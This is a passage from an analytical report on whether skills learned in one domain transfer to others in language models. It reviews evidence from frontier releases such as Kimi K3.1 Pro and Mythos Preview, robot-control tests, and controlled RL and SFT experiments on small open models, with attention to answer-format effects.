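The seven months are also measured against the trend in hacking alone. They would suggest special training if Mythos Preview had been on trend in everything else, but its general ability seems to have jumped too. Mythos Preview's time horizon, as forecast from Anthropic's capability index, was about twice Claude Opus 4.7's, which fits Anthropic's account.

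Even so, a model can learn about security without training on anything its developer would call a security task. Ordinary code comes with bug reports and fixes, many of which concern security, and writing an exploit is a kind of programming. If this was transfer, it was between closely related skills, so it is weak evidence about whether training in coding would improve a less related capability, such as memory.

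A comparison between two versions of Anthropic's Mythos Preview would be more informative. Epoch AI distinguishes an early version, which was very close to GPT-5.5 in these tests, from the much stronger version that Anthropic gave to its partners in April. Something in the training between the two versions made a large difference. If it was only additional training in general coding and reasoning, the case for transfer would be much stronger.

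### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot made a comparison of this kind by training a model with and without security material. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from October 2026, is the company's July model, Kimi K3, with much more post-training (the stage after pretraining, which includes RL). Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that the model's ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities rose steadily as Moonshot added post-training. The company traced this to security content in its general training data and to security tasks among its RL problems. For the public release, it removed both but kept ordinary coding tasks.

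Moonshot's test allows three attempts to produce working exploits for recently disclosed flaws in real software. The version trained with the security material solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released model 81.0%. Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

The score rose 57.2 points above K3's with the security material and 47.7 points, or 83% as much, without it. In log-odds, which allow for the test's ceiling, the figure is 73%. Most of the improvement therefore didn't depend on the material that Moonshot removed. Removing it still doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%. But AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found the released model about level with one of Anthropic's strongest models from June on three new simulated networks.

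The obvious interpretation is that general gains in coding and long agentic work carried over to hacking. There are at least three other possibilities, and they could all be partly true:

- The removal may have been incomplete. Some ordinary coding data is relevant to security, and Moonshot may not have recognised all of it.
- K3 may already have had the knowledge. K3.1 Pro builds on the same pretrained model, so it kept whatever K3 had learned about security, and further RL may only have made it better at using that knowledge.
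- K3's score may have been unusually low for such a capable model, which would have left easy gains. The Decoder reports that K3 was well behind leading US models on exploit tests. It connects this with an accusation by the US science adviser Michael Kratsios that Moonshot had trained K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Fable. If that is true, K3 may have copied many of Fable's general skills but few of its hacking skills.

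Maier concludes that nobody deliberately trained the model to hack. That is hard to reconcile with the security tasks in the RL training mix, at least for the version that scored 90.5%.

K3.1 Pro's other scores are hard to reconcile with a single ability that raises every score. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, lists independent results for both models, mostly from Artificial Analysis. The last column converts each change to log-odds.

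| Test | Kimi K3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line jobs) | 13% | 67% | 2.6 |
| AutomationBench-AA (business software) | 58% | 73% | 0.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 47% | 52% | 0.2 |
| CritPt (physics problems) | 23% | 25% | 0.1 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 59% | 61% | 0.1 |

If a single ability had produced all these changes, Terminal-Bench's slope would have to be 13 times as steep as Humanity's Last Exam's. By comparison, the slopes of WeirdML and ARC-AGI in the ECI differ by a factor of less than three. K3.1 Pro therefore almost certainly improved at something that command-line work requires and exam questions don't. Franzen similarly sees more evidence of better task execution than of an equal improvement in every kind of reasoning.

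Moonshot's Kimi blog describes RL across hundreds of domains at once, so many of the gains probably came from separate, direct training on those skills. Some of the rise on Terminal-Bench may also be specific to that test, since the score on Moonshot's own benchmark of long coding jobs rose only from 55.95% to 61.2%.

### Language models that control robots

Robot control looks very different from the text and code that language models mostly learn from, so success there would be stronger evidence of transfer. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which language models control a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The models use the same kind of scaffold as they do for coding. For each of ten household and industrial tasks, a model gets five practice episodes and can keep only the notes and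 code it writes. It then attempts the task in ten new scenes, each with a different room, lighting and layout.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Results varied widely by task. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode, and GPT-6.2 Astra had perfect scores at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. If the navigation episodes all counted as successes, these four tasks account for 40 of GPT-6.2 Astra's 61 successes, and it succeeded in 21 of the 60 episodes on the other six. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models together got five dishes into the rack, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine.

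新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, a Chinese news article, reports a similar divide in a different simulated test. General-purpose models beat specialised robot models at following instructions and understanding space, but all four lost to a specialised model at manipulation, such as opening doors and pouring. One model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it badly, then lifted it properly once instructed to hold the handles. The models' general knowledge evidently transferred to robots better than their hand control did.

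Memory also helped. With a record of its earlier actions, the system put blocks into a box in all four layouts the researchers tried. Without that record, it succeeded in two, and in the other two it picked up the block but kept repeating the same failed placement. Four layouts are a small sample, but this is the kind of failure to expect when a task needs several abilities at once and one is missing.

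Language models have also quickly become better at controlling physical robots. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that XDOF, a robotics company, tested models on 16 tasks with a two-armed robot, each repeated 30 times. The average success rate rose from 19.6% with GPT-6 Astra to 41.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra two months later. The newer model unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) now ranks language models in the top two places of its index, ahead of every system built specifically for robots.

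GPT-6 Astra's other scores suggest that its skill with robots came from something narrower than general ability. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gave it 61 on a general intelligence index, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol, and put it only two points higher on a coding index. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, connects its skill with robots to a jump in spatial reasoning. The model had also become much better at operating computers and building 3D models. All three skills require turning what the model sees into exact positions, so training on screens and 3D software could plausibly have helped with robots while leaving the general index unchanged.

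It's also possible that OpenAI trained its models on robot data directly. The company employs robotics staff, one of whom used GPT-6 Astra to make a robot arm paint the Golden Gate Bridge. Without knowing what was in the training data, we can't tell whether the models' skill with robots transferred from other abilities or came from training on robot data.

The best evidence for transfer in these releases is Moonshot's comparison, in which most of the gain in hacking survived the removal of security material. Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview also suggests transfer, but it depends on the company's own description of its training. DeepSeek-R1 suggests that capabilities need separate effort, since much better reasoning brought little improvement in software engineering and none in function calling. K3.1 Pro's small gains on exam questions and the "Claudiness" component in Epoch AI's data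 suggest the same. The robot results fit either explanation. Where transfer seems to have happened, the two skills had a lot in common, which supports Thomson's idea of overlapping abilities more than a single ability behind everything.

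## Training on one kind of problem and testing on others

Researchers can run a controlled test of transfer on any open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. They train a copy on a single kind of problem, then compare it with the original on other kinds. It can still be hard to tell what transferred, because a model's score rises if it reasons better but also if it only learns to put its answer where the scoring program checks.

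### Program code in pretraining

Some earlier experiments changed the text used in pretraining. Code typically makes up about 10% to 30% of that text, according to *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* (2026), and many researchers suspected that it also improves reasoning in ordinary language. *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) lists their reasons: code is logically consistent, less ambiguous than prose, and built from smaller parts.

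*At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?* (2023) compared a model trained on text and code with models trained on text alone. The model trained on code did better on most reasoning tasks, even though most of them had nothing to do with programming. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) varied the proportion of Python code mixed with web text in steps, with five training runs at each step. Replacing up to half of the text with code left scores on language tasks about the same but greatly raised scores on a test of keeping track of a changing situation. The gain was less clear with another collection of web text, probably because it already contained some code.

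Aryabumi and colleagues (2024) studied the question more thoroughly and put the best share of code at about 25%. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) revised this to between 15% and 25% for reasoning in ordinary language. Aryabumi and colleagues kept the total amount of data fixed, so adding code meant removing text. *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (2024) also tests a design that keeps the amount of text fixed and adds code to it. Neither design completely isolates the effect of code. A loss in language skill in the first may come from training on less text, and a gain in the second may come from training on more data.

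Recent results are less favourable to code. *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* pretrained models of several sizes from scratch on a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, and separated algorithmic code from ordinary application code. The algorithmic code traded off mainly against performance on tasks that require a lot of knowledge, and mathematical data traded off mainly against performance on tasks that require broad reasoning. Some of the benefit that earlier studies credited to code may therefore have come from other material in their code collections.

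*The Magic Correlations* (2026) compared models whose training data was 25%, 35% or 45% code. At 1 billion parameters, models trained on more code tended to score lower on two tests of everyday physical reasoning (correlations of −0.94 and −0.77) and higher on three tests that the paper groups as social reasoning (0.24 to 0.51). With only nine data mixtures, chance alone would produce a correlation of 0.51 or stronger, in either direction, about one time in six, so the evidence for the losses is much better than the evidence for the gains. The paper also warns that effects found in small models may not extend to larger ones.

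### Mathematics by imitation or by reward

Other experiments vary only the training that comes after pretraining. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) began *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* by testing more than 20 open-weight reasoning models that other groups had built. They sorted 12 benchmarks into mathematics, other reasoning (science, programming, planning and medical exams), and tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions.

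They summarised the results with a Transferability Index. For each benchmark, they took the model's gain as a fraction of the score before training, then averaged these fractions within each group to get $\Delta R$. The index for a group $g$ is

$$\mathrm{TI}_g = 100 \times \frac{\Delta R_g}{\Delta R_{\text{math}}}$$

If mathematics scores rise by an average of 50% and other reasoning scores by 20%, the index for other reasoning is 40. A negative index means the group's scores fell while mathematics scores rose.

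On the tasks that need little reasoning, all nine models trained by SFT had a negative index, ranging from −3 to −166. Five of the six trained by RL had a positive one. But seven of the nine SFT models started from versions that already followed instructions well, while all six RL models started from base models, which had less ability on these tasks to lose. The audit therefore can't show that the training method caused the difference.

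Huan and colleagues removed that problem with a controlled experiment. They trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a 14-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, on the same 47,000 mathematics problems, one with SFT and the other with RL. For SFT, a larger Qwen model wrote solutions, and the copy was trained to imitate those that reached the right answer. The RL copy was given no solutions. It attempted each problem 16 times and got a reward for a correct final answer. The algorithm, GRPO, then raised the probability of attempts that scored above the average for that problem.

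| Test | Before | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA (medical exams) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
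| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| HaluEval (spotting false statements) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

The two methods raised mathematics and science scores by similar amounts, but the SFT copy got worse at programming and scored 27 points lower on following instructions, while the RL copy held steady or improved on every test.

The individual scores are more informative than the index. The RL copy's index for other reasoning is about 80, but ACPBench supplies 87% of the gain behind it, and without that one test the index would be about 15. A second SFT copy, which imitated short solutions instead of long ones, has an index of 741.5. It earned that by hardly improving at mathematics, since the formula then divides by a very small number. (The paper also prints an average of 60.0 for the RL copy on other reasoning, but the four scores average 51.0.)

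Huan and colleagues then measured how far each method had moved the model from its starting point. They used KL divergence, which compares two models' probabilities for the next token and is zero if they are identical. On IFEval, it was 0.019 for the RL copy and 0.283 for the SFT copy that imitated short solutions. On MATH500, it was 0.084 and 0.372. In one example, a request for a resignation email, RL had changed the ranking of 14 tokens in the answer and SFT had changed 158. But the SFT copy's answer had far more tokens that could change, because it got stuck repeating itself for 3,120 tokens.

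A third measure used PCA to track the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. On mathematics, their average position moved by 8.5 in the copy trained with RL and by 19.2 in the copy trained with SFT on long solutions. But on tasks that need little reasoning, where the two copies' scores differed most, the shifts were nearly equal, at 36.9 and 38.2, so this measure can't explain why one copy lost so much more than the other.

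RL may do less damage because the model learns from its own attempts, which are close to what it would normally write. But the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, was 50 times as high for SFT as for RL. The experiment compares two standard recipes, so it doesn't establish that imitation itself caused the losses.

### Learning the answer format

A model gets credit only if it solves the problem and gives the answer in a form the scoring program can read. Suppose a model solves 70% of problems and gives readable answers 58% of the time. If the two are independent, it scores 40.6%. If training raises the share of readable answers to 95%, the score rises to 66.5%, although the model is no better at solving problems.

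Something like this probably happened on ACPBench. Its questions are multiple choice, and 10.7% is less than random guessing would score with nine options. Both SFT copies also gained nearly 60 points, even though one had improved little at mathematics. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) later repeated the experiment with the same base model and almost the same problems. In that set-up, the untrained model scored 54.3%, and RL raised this to 66.1%. About four-fifths of the original 55-point gain therefore seems to come from how the first team ran the test.

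Scores on other tests also rose less in the later experiment, by 4.9 points instead of 15.1 on science questions and by 5.9 instead of 10.9 on programming. IFEval and HaluEval scores, which had risen slightly in the first experiment, each fell by nearly 7 points. The two teams trained the same model on almost the same data and got opposite effects on these two tests, so changes of a few points in a single run are weak evidence of transfer.

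Reading comprehension scores rose far more, from 11.8 to 53.6 on CoQA after training on mathematics alone. Mathematics problems are unlikely to teach a model to read stories that much better. CoQA compares each response with a short reference answer, so a model can score much higher by learning to answer briefly and stop.

Format can also make losses look worse than they are. HaluEval's questions have yes-or-no answers, so guessing would score about 50%, and the SFT copy's 2.3% can't measure its judgement. Alibaba's own instruction-tuned Qwen3-14B has a thinking mode and a direct mode that use the same weights. Huan and colleagues measured 70.7% on HaluEval in direct mode and 5.5% in thinking mode, and 90.5% and 42.9% on instruction following. A model can therefore score very badly on these tests without having lost the ability. Long thinking doesn't fully explain the low scores, though,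 because the SFT copy that imitated short solutions scored only 3.3% on HaluEval.

Other experiments suggest that mathematics scores in Qwen models are unusually easy to raise. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) cites work in which random or even incorrect rewards produced significant gains in Qwen models, with a much weaker effect in other model families. A Qwen model that gets better at mathematics after training on logic puzzles may therefore not have learned any mathematics from the puzzles.

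### Which domains gain from training on others

Cheng, Hao and colleagues built Guru, a set of 92,000 checkable problems in six domains: mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation (predicting a program's output without running it) and tables. They used RL to train copies of two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, each copy on 3,000 problems from a single domain. The models improved at mathematics, code and science after training on other domains, but improved meaningfully at logic, simulation and tables only after training on problems from the same domain.

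The researchers think the difference comes from pretraining. The base models had been trained on a lot of mathematics, code and science, so any RL could bring out skills they already had, whereas the other three domains required new ones. They didn't vary the pretraining data, so this remains a hypothesis.

They also tried to limit the effect of answer format by continuing each run until its scores levelled off, giving every run the same prompt, and checking the pattern on the larger model, which follows instructions better. These precautions make comparisons between training domains fairer, but they don't remove format learning from the gain over the base model, since every copy had time to learn the format. Format learning could also explain why easy tests gained the most from training on other domains, while competition mathematics gained much less and the ARC-AGI grid puzzles hardly at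 all.

Training only on hard problems in one domain sometimes hurt transfer to easier tasks in another. When the researchers trained the smaller model only on difficult mathematics, its AIME score was 5.9 points higher than after training on the full range of problems, but its score on writing short programs was 9.2 points lower. Its score on a harder programming test barely changed.

The benefit of mathematics training can be narrow. At the 32-billion-parameter size, Open-Reasoner-Zero, which other researchers trained mainly on mathematics, scored 47.5% on AIME, compared with 34.9% for a model trained on all of Guru. On Zebra puzzles, in which the solver deduces who lives where from a list of clues, Open-Reasoner-Zero scored 0.5% and the Guru model scored 45.2%. Zebra scoring gives partial credit, so a score near zero suggests that Open-Reasoner-Zero's answers were often unreadable, and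 its result may understate its ability at logic.

In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar division with a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Base, and 5,000 problems from each of four domains. The table gives the gain in percentage points from the first training step to the last.

| Training data | Mathematics test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
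| Mathematics | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

Training on logic puzzles raised the mathematics score almost as much as training on mathematics did. If the model had mainly been learning mathematics, the mathematics training should have helped much more. A better answer format alone could also produce a rise about as large as the one after mathematics training, from 40.6% to 66.3%. On GPQA, the science test, guessing gives 25%. Mathematics training raised the model's score there from around 10% to 19.6%, which is still worse than guessing, so the 9-point gain is no evidence of better scientific reasoning.

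Transfer looked broader in Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues' (2025) *REASONING GYM*, a library of more than 100 programs that generate and check new problems. They trained an instruction-tuned Qwen model with 3 billion parameters. Training on algorithmic tasks raised the model's algebra score from 23.8% to 52.9% and its geometry score from 0.8% to 23.2%. Training on logic raised its score on a set of pattern-recognition tasks from 11.6% to 24.9%. There were also small losses, such as 2.3 points on ARC puzzles after training on algebra.

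Training on games raised the model's algebra score by 21.8 points, but this gain is hard to explain as a transferred skill because the model barely learned the games. In a separate test, training on some games raised its score on a new one only from 0% to 3.3%. The model may have picked up a more general habit, such as working through a problem in steps or formatting its answer properly. The training included a separate reward for format.

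Stojanovski and colleagues also trained two models of about the same size on the library's mathematics tasks and tested them on the established MATH benchmark. Although the training and the test both covered mathematics, the gain depended heavily on the starting model. Qwen improved by 9.7 points, but Meta's Llama improved by only 1.1.

### The order of training

Yang and colleagues also trained models on two or three domains in sequence. A model that learned mathematics first and science second scored 83.3% on mathematics and 40.8% on science. A model trained in the reverse order scored 77.8% on mathematics and 25.4% on science. Its science score had been 38.3% before the mathematics training, which erased nearly half of the gain from the science training.

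The drop could be real forgetting, which would matter for any system that has to keep learning, but it could also come from the change in question format. The science training used only multiple-choice questions, while mathematics problems usually ask for a number or an expression. The model may have lost the habit of choosing a lettered option while keeping much of the science, which would explain why its score fell almost exactly to the level of guessing.

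Format doesn't explain the logic results as easily. A model trained only on logic scored 88.1% on it, while one trained on science, then mathematics, then logic scored 63.8%. Logic came last, so no later training could have erased what the model learned about it. The earlier training seems to have made logic harder to learn, which is the opposite of the mutual reinforcement that van der Maas and colleagues proposed for people.

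Training on all three domains in one run avoided most of these losses. The resulting model scored 80.4% on mathematics, 40.0% on science and 95.4% on logic. Its logic score is higher than that of the model trained only on logic, but the comparison is uncertain because that model had scored 97.7% in the researchers' measurements during training. Cheng, Hao and colleagues also found that training on a mixture of all six Guru domains matched or beat training on a single one. Their mixture contained as many problems from each domain as the single-domain runs did, so the 15,000 problems from the other five domains did little harm.

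### The same problems, two base models

The clearest evidence that transfer depends on the starting model comes from Cheng, Huang and colleagues. Besides the Qwen base model, they trained Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT, using the same 48,000 mathematics problems and the same RL method. On eight of the 14 tests outside mathematics, one model improved and the other got worse. On six of those eight, both changes were larger than two points:

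| Test | Qwen, before and after | Gemma, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| CodeContests (programming) | 21.0 → 23.6 | 24.4 → 21.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| Science (a second set of questions) | 42.2 → 46.4 | 36.7 → 32.5 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 50.0 → 63.5 | 76.5 → 68.1 |
| ToolUse (calling software tools) | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |

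Both models also got worse at following instructions and spotting false statements, and did worse on two safety tests. These results are hard to explain if mathematics training strengthens a single general ability.

The two models differed in more than their family. Gemma had already been instruction-tuned, while Qwen was a base model, so Qwen had more to gain from learning how to answer. Gemma also learned much less mathematics, which left less improvement to transfer. Its score on AIME 2024 rose by 2.5 points, compared with 18.8 for Qwen.

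After SFT on mathematics, Gemma got worse on all 14 tests, while Qwen got worse on ten and better on four. RL doesn't always transfer better than SFT. On GPQA-Diamond, the SFT version of Qwen scored 56.1% and the RL version scored 47.3%. The solutions used for SFT came from a larger Qwen model, and may have suited Qwen better than Gemma. Some of the losses look suspicious, such as both models scoring zero on the second set of science questions. The test allowed at most 4,096 tokens, and a model trained to write long reasoning could easily reach that limit before answering.

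Cheng, Huang and colleagues also added 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training. The CodeContests score rose by another 6.6 points, as expected. More surprisingly, the AIME 2024 score rose from 33.1% to 46.2%, even though the training run wasn't extended, which left room for fewer mathematics problems. This looks like substantial transfer from code to mathematics, but the experiment needs repeating because scores differ so much between teams.

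### RL as a change in which strategies a model uses

Cheng, Huang and colleagues explain these mixed results by treating a model's answer as two steps. The model first chooses a strategy, such as simplifying an equation or searching through every case, and then carries it out. In their theory, RL on one set of problems changes how often the model chooses each strategy on other problems.

Let $\pi_0(z)$ be the chance that the base model chooses strategy $z$ on a new problem. Each strategy gets support from the training problems it can solve, and problems that the model represents as similar to the new one count for more. Let $S$ be the set of strategies with the most support. After enough training,

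$$\pi_{\text{RL}}(z) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\pi_0(z)}{\sum_{k \in S} \pi_0(k)} & \text{if } z \in S \\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose a base model uses strategies A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and training favours A and B equally. A and B then split all the probability in their original 2:1 ratio, so A rises to 0.67, B to 0.33, and C falls to 0. The model now chooses the right strategy slightly more often on tasks that require B, but it fails every task that requires C, even though it can still carry out C.

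In this theory, SFT can suppress useful strategies more than RL does, because it reinforces only the strategies in the examples, while RL rewards any strategy that reaches the right answer. If the teacher solved every similar problem with A, the student would stop using B, even though B would have worked.

The theory can also explain why the same training improves one model and makes another worse. Suppose a task can be solved with B or C, but not with A or a fourth strategy, D. Training again favours A and B, and the models stop using C and D. A model that starts by using A, B, C and D with probabilities 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 goes from a 40% chance of choosing a working strategy to 60%, because it no longer uses D on 40% of its attempts. A model that starts with probabilities 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 goes from 30% to 25%, because it loses C and gains little from dropping D.

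These results depend on strong assumptions:

- All tasks draw on one fixed list of strategies, and training doesn't change how the model represents a problem.
- The model has enough capacity to fit every training problem separately.
- Training runs until it settles, with a very small penalty for moving away from the base model. With no penalty at all, the model would keep only the working strategies it had used most often at the start. In the first example that would leave A alone, so a task requiring B would also fail.
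- To turn strategy choices into scores, the theory also assumes that training doesn't make the model any better or worse at carrying out a strategy on the new task.

Real training breaks several of these assumptions. For example, Huan and colleagues measured changes in hidden states after RL and used no penalty. The researchers also have no independent way to tell which strategies belong in $S$ for a real benchmark. The theory can therefore explain a gain or loss afterwards, but hasn't yet predicted one.

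There is some direct evidence that RL narrows the range of strategies a model uses. Researchers collected 16 answers to each of 240 questions from Qwen before and after RL, and used another language model to group the answers by strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. In one programming problem, the base model used three methods, including binary search, and the trained model used binary search in all 16 answers.

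However, 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that didn't appear in the base model's 16 answers to the same question. RL may have taught the model something new in those cases. But a strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 answers, so many of these strategies may have been rare in the base model rather than new.

Results are mixed when models get many more attempts at each problem. On AIME 2024, mathematics training raised Qwen's success on a single attempt from 15.7% to 33.5%, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts fell from 90.0% to 83.3%. That fall represents two of the 30 problems. The base model had solved one of them only three times and the other only once, so the fall could easily be chance. On BoxNet, a task from *REASONING GYM*, the share solved at least once rose from 34% to 51%. Mathematics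 training evidently helped the model solve some problems on a different task that it had not solved before, either by teaching it new strategies or by making very rare ones common enough to appear.

### From small open models to frontier models

These experiments can show that training on one kind of problem changes performance on others, sometimes for the worse. They are much weaker evidence about the size, or even the direction, of the effects in frontier models. The models in the RL experiments have 3 to 32 billion parameters, nearly all belong to the Qwen family, and most training runs used only a few thousand to tens of thousands of problems. If Qwen and Gemma can respond to the same data in opposite ways, a frontier model could respond differently from both.

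A model's size may affect transfer less than its starting point does. Cheng, Hao and colleagues found very similar patterns of transfer at 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. But a base model can gain many points by learning how to present an answer, and a frontier model has already made that gain during its extensive training. Its skills could therefore appear to transfer less than in these experiments, even if just as much of its reasoning carried over.

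Transfer is also hard to extrapolate from early training, even within a single model. Cheng, Huang and colleagues fitted curves to the first 200 steps of Qwen's training and compared them with its scores up to step 350. The curves predicted mathematics scores well but were much less reliable for programming and planning. Frontier developers' training runs are far longer than 350 steps.

Frontier developers also train on many domains together. Moonshot, for instance, describes RL across hundreds of domains for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Since mixing domains prevented most of the losses in the small models, interference between skills is probably weaker in frontier models than the single-domain experiments suggest. Mixing also makes it hard to tell which domain produced each gain. To measure how much one domain helped the rest, a developer would have to train a second copy of the model without that domain.

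## Transfer between reasoning, agentic work and computer use

Mathematics problems are easy to collect and grade, but good recordings of agents completing real tasks are scarce. If training on reasoning also made models better at agentic work and computer use, developers would need much less agentic data. Several groups have tested this by training small open models to answer questions and then evaluating them on agentic tasks, or by training them on agentic tasks and then evaluating them on questions.

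### From mathematics to tool use

In *rStar2-Agent*, Shang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to solve mathematics problems with a tool that runs Python code. They began with SFT on about 220,000 examples of function calls, instructions and chat, which taught the model to write tool calls but not to reason. They then ran 510 steps of RL on 42,000 mathematics problems. The model could write code, read the output and continue, and it was rewarded only for a correct final answer.

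| Test | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 3.3 | 80.6 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.1 | 60.9 |
| BFCL v3 (calling software functions) | 63.1 | 60.8 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.7 | 83.4 |
| Arena-Hard (chat) | 86.8 | 86.6 |

The science score rose by nearly 19 points even though the RL data contained no science. Answer format probably explains less of this gain than it did in the experiments on base models, because the model already scored well above the 25% expected from guessing. A habit of reasoning at length may explain much of it, since the model's answers to its training problems grew from about 1,000 tokens to 8,000. The model could also run Python on the science questions.

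The general tool-use score fell slightly, even though the model had become better at using its own tool, Python. The training method favoured the successful attempts with the fewest tool errors, and the share of failed Python calls kept falling. But practice with one tool doesn't teach a model to choose between many unfamiliar functions and fill in their arguments. SFT had also already brought the model slightly above Alibaba's own Qwen3-14B on this test (63.1% to 61.5%), so few easy gains may have been left. It seems that reasoning training improved what the model did between tool calls, while calling new tools needed separate training. This matches DeepSeek-R1, which reasoned far better than its predecessor but was worse at function calling.

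RL can even discourage tool use. *Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning* (2026) describes a model that could either call a tool or answer directly. It used tools in about 27% of its attempts at first, and between 20% and 35% throughout training. On about 40% of the questions where it tried a tool, every tool-using attempt failed, compared with about 25% for attempts without tools. Because GRPO compares attempts at the same question, these failures train the model to avoid the tool, even where a better call would have worked.

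*When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) traces a similar problem to retries. Models tend to call a tool again after an error, so failed attempts often contain many tool calls, and penalizing those attempts also penalizes the model's efforts to recover. A method that corrects for this raised average accuracy on six reasoning benchmarks by 4.6 points in a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 3.6 points in a 3-billion-parameter one.

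There is also some evidence from inside the training process. A gradient is the direction in which training would change the weights to improve an objective. If training takes a small step of size $\varepsilon$ along the gradient for reasoning, $g_r$, the effect on tool use is approximately

$$\Delta_{\text{tool}} \approx \varepsilon\, (g_r \cdot g_a)$$

where $g_a$ is the gradient for tool use. *Reasoning and Tool-use Compete in Agentic RL* (2026) reports that the two gradients are nearly perpendicular, which makes this product close to zero. Gradients for the same kind of text from different attempts had much smaller angles between them, so the result isn't just a property of models with billions of weights.

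This is better evidence that the two skills don't transfer than that they interfere. The paper interprets it as competition because one update has to compromise between two directions, but perpendicular directions aren't opposed. If the gradients are equally long, a step halfway between them still makes about 71% as much progress on each objective as a step devoted to that objective alone. The measurement also covers only small steps, and some of the angle may reflect how different a tool call looks from ordinary prose.

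Good reasoning may help an agent use tools it already knows. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (2025) found that agents that reasoned longer before acting made fewer tool calls, and more than 70% of those calls succeeded. But this comparison was between different models, so the stronger ones may have been better at both reasoning and tool use.

### From household tasks to mathematics and science

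In *Agentic Critical Training*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for transfer in the opposite direction. They trained copies of Qwen3-8B on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as cleaning a spoon and putting it on a table. Some copies learned to imitate an expert's actions through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In Agentic Critical Training (ACT), the model sees, in random order, the expert's action and an alternative suggested by the original model. It reasons about both and is rewarded for choosing the expert's.

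None of the copies received any mathematics or science during this training. The table gives average scores with the standard deviation over three runs of each test.

| Training on household tasks | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.93 ± 0.74 | 51.52 ± 1.89 |
| Imitation | 87.00 ± 0.33 | 44.61 ± 0.95 |
| Imitation with written reflections | 86.86 ± 0.25 | 51.85 ± 0.63 |
| Imitation with written comparisons of actions | 81.00 ± 0.86 | 52.53 ± 1.65 |
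| Imitation with corrected mistakes | 86.53 ± 0.81 | 52.86 ± 1.04 |
| Imitation, then RL | 87.07 ± 0.77 | 52.36 ± 1.32 |
| ACT | 87.73 ± 0.19 | 53.37 ± 0.63 |

ACT has the highest score on both tests, but its gains over the untrained model are only 0.80 and 1.85 points, or about four questions on each test. The 1.85-point gain in science is about 1.6 times its standard error, which chance could easily produce, especially when ACT is the best of six trained versions. The 6.91-point science loss after imitation is nearly six times its standard error. These standard errors cover only the variation between repeated tests of the same trained model. Repeating the training might give a different result, and that variation could matter more than the noise in the test.

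Imitation probably didn't erase the model's knowledge of science, because the copy trained with RL after imitation scored 52.36%, even though that RL also used only household tasks. More likely, imitating short sequences of actions disrupted the model's reasoning. On one physics question, the imitation copy wrote nearly 38,000 characters before guessing wrongly, while the ACT copy reached the right answer in under 11,000. It isn't clear why the same imitation didn't harm mathematics. The safest conclusion is that agentic training can damage reasoning if it relies on imitation alone, while the evidence that it can improve reasoning is weak.

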